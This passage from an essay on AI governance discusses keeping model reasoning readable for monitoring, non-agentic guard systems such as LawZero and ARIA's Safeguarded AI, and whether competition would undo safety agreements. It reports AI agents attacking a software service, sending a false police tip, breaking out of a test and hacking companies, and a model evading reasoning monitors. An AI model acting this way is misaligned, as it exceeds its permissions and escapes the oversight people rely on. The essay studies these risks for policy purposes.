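Only the few companies that train the largest models would have to agree to keep reasoning readable at the frontier, but they include competitors in the United States and China. In September Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, called for leading developers to commit never to train a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at frontier scale. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster formerly at OpenAI, urged Pachocki to help set up an industry-wide standard, which he said would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Pachocki wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards that developers must meet before they continue.

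A badly written rule could make monitoring worse. If a regulator required models' reasoning to look harmless, developers might train for that appearance and teach models to hide their intentions. Reasoning stays legible under some kinds of training pressure, and *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a framework for telling which rewards cause the problem. Such a framework could help regulators target only the harmful rewards.

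### Could non-agentic systems replace agents?

A system that only predicts is a close substitute for an agent when people want an answer, a forecast or a list of promising molecules, but a poor one when they want a program written, tested and fixed. A person could carry out or approve every step the system suggested, but the time adds up quickly. Approving 1,000 steps at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours.

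Non-agentic systems may therefore be more useful as guards on agents. If a predictor checked the same 1,000 steps and referred only the riskiest 1 percent to a person, the approvals would take five minutes. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reports that the laboratory wants organisations to use Scientist AI this way. The guard would add to companies' computing costs without replacing their agents, so they would need a reason to keep paying for it.

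Much of the danger depends on the ability to act. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter 2026, written with Cullen O'Keefe) lists incidents at several companies besides the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, Anthropic agents sent a false tip to a police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test and hacked several companies. A system that could only answer questions would not have done these things by itself, though a person could still misuse its answers.

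Early warning has helped less with agents than with latent reasoning. Writers warned about agents years ago, but companies now sell them widely and use them to develop new models. An agreement to limit agents would also be hard to check, because the same network can answer one question or work for days, depending on the software around it and the permissions it has. Inspectors could see which products a company sells, but they would need continuous access to know how it uses its models internally.

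Many more parties are also involved. Anyone who downloads a capable model can turn it into an agent with a short program, so a ban on agents would have to cover users and the suppliers of downloadable models as well as a few leading developers. Narrower rules seem more practical, such as requiring an independent guard for agents that can change critical computer systems.

### LawZero and Safeguarded AI

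Bengio's non-profit LawZero is the main attempt to build a general non-agentic system. When it launched in June 2025, it had 15 staff and $30 million, which he expected to last about 18 months. Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that it had raised more than $35 million by August. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reports that Canada's government later signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer", without naming a sum.

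LawZero's results so far are mainly theoretical. Bengio and his colleagues have argued formally that a suitably trained predictor could honestly predict what agents will do without itself choosing outputs to achieve a goal. The argument applies to a predictor whose estimates are close to the probabilities the evidence supports, and engineers still have to show that a large network can produce such estimates. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale. The system can't be fairly compared with commercial agents until it is complete.

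Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has given £59 million to its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which began in 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's actions. ARIA set aside £18 million for a team to develop the necessary machine learning.

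ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. He also thought ARIA would probably not have found a suitable team. ARIA moved the money to software tools for writing and checking proofs. His successor, Ammann, adds in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

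The programme, which ends in 2027, now concentrates on using ordinary AI agents to build systems that people can verify. In September 2026 it opened a call for teams to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team will try to break. This approach no longer aims to change the form of AI itself, but it may spread more easily because AI companies have their own reasons to use the tools. Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, since a proof must cover every case.

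LawZero's $35 million and Safeguarded AI's £59 million total roughly $115 million. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, they spend $115 million in less than an hour and a half. The comparison exaggerates the difference in research effort, because most of the larger sum pays for data centres and equipment that serve many purposes. Still, the gap is large enough that a non-profit with a promising design would need a government or a large company to help build it at full scale.

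### Has the investment already fixed the route?

One view is that spending of $725 billion a year has already fixed the form of advanced AI. Companies have built chips, software and data around large neural networks, and they need products, such as agents, that will soon pay for the investment. Latent reasoning could also become entrenched quickly once developers adopt it. The researcher Alex Mallen warned in September that groups of agents might start communicating in internal numbers because it is more efficient, and that returning to natural language would then be very costly.

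The opposing view is that AI is unusually easy to redirect. OpenAI replaced its flagship model within three months in 2026, whereas a nuclear power station runs for decades. The same graphics processors can train a transformer, a hybrid or a world model, so a company can change its design without rebuilding its data centres. ARIA redirected a third of its programme's budget after a few conversations, although no customers yet depended on that work.

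The second view is more convincing for readable reasoning, because the investment commits companies to large amounts of computation but not to latent reasoning. The first view is stronger for agents, because businesses are reorganising work around them and would lose more than a model's design if they had to stop using them. Since model generations are short, a developer can correct a mistake in the next model, but it can lose monitorability just as fast. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's new flagship evades monitoring of its reasoning better than its predecessor in some tests.

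### Would competition undo an agreement?

Sceptics argue that competition will favour the most capable form, whatever developers promise. Models came to reason in words because doing so improved their answers, not because it made them easier to supervise. If latent reasoning becomes much better, a company that refuses to use it will lose customers to one that does. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks readable reasoning is so fragile that strategies depending on it are doomed. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that people should not break a useful safeguard early just because it will eventually fail, especially when there is no replacement.

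Competition rewards more than raw ability, because customers and developers also want systems that do what they ask. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects poor monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible development. OpenAI says its safety requirements have slowed its releases and led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. This shows that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay, but this one followed serious incidents, and a less cautious competitor might not have waited.

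The objection therefore depends largely on the size of the monitorability tax. An agreement among a few developers could plausibly survive a cost of a few percent, particularly with outside inspection, but it would be much harder to maintain if latent reasoning let a rival do the same work for half the price. Governments could then change the incentive by refusing to buy or license systems that nobody can monitor, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that kept using CFCs.

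If developers could reliably read a network's internal numbers, they could use latent reasoning and still monitor it, which would remove much of the conflict. One OpenAI employee predicted in September that methods for reading these numbers would match or beat chain-of-thought monitoring within a year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted it, and warned that they might do better only because written reasoning was no longer useful for monitoring. Until such methods work, developers who keep reasoning readable preserve an option that would be hard to recover.
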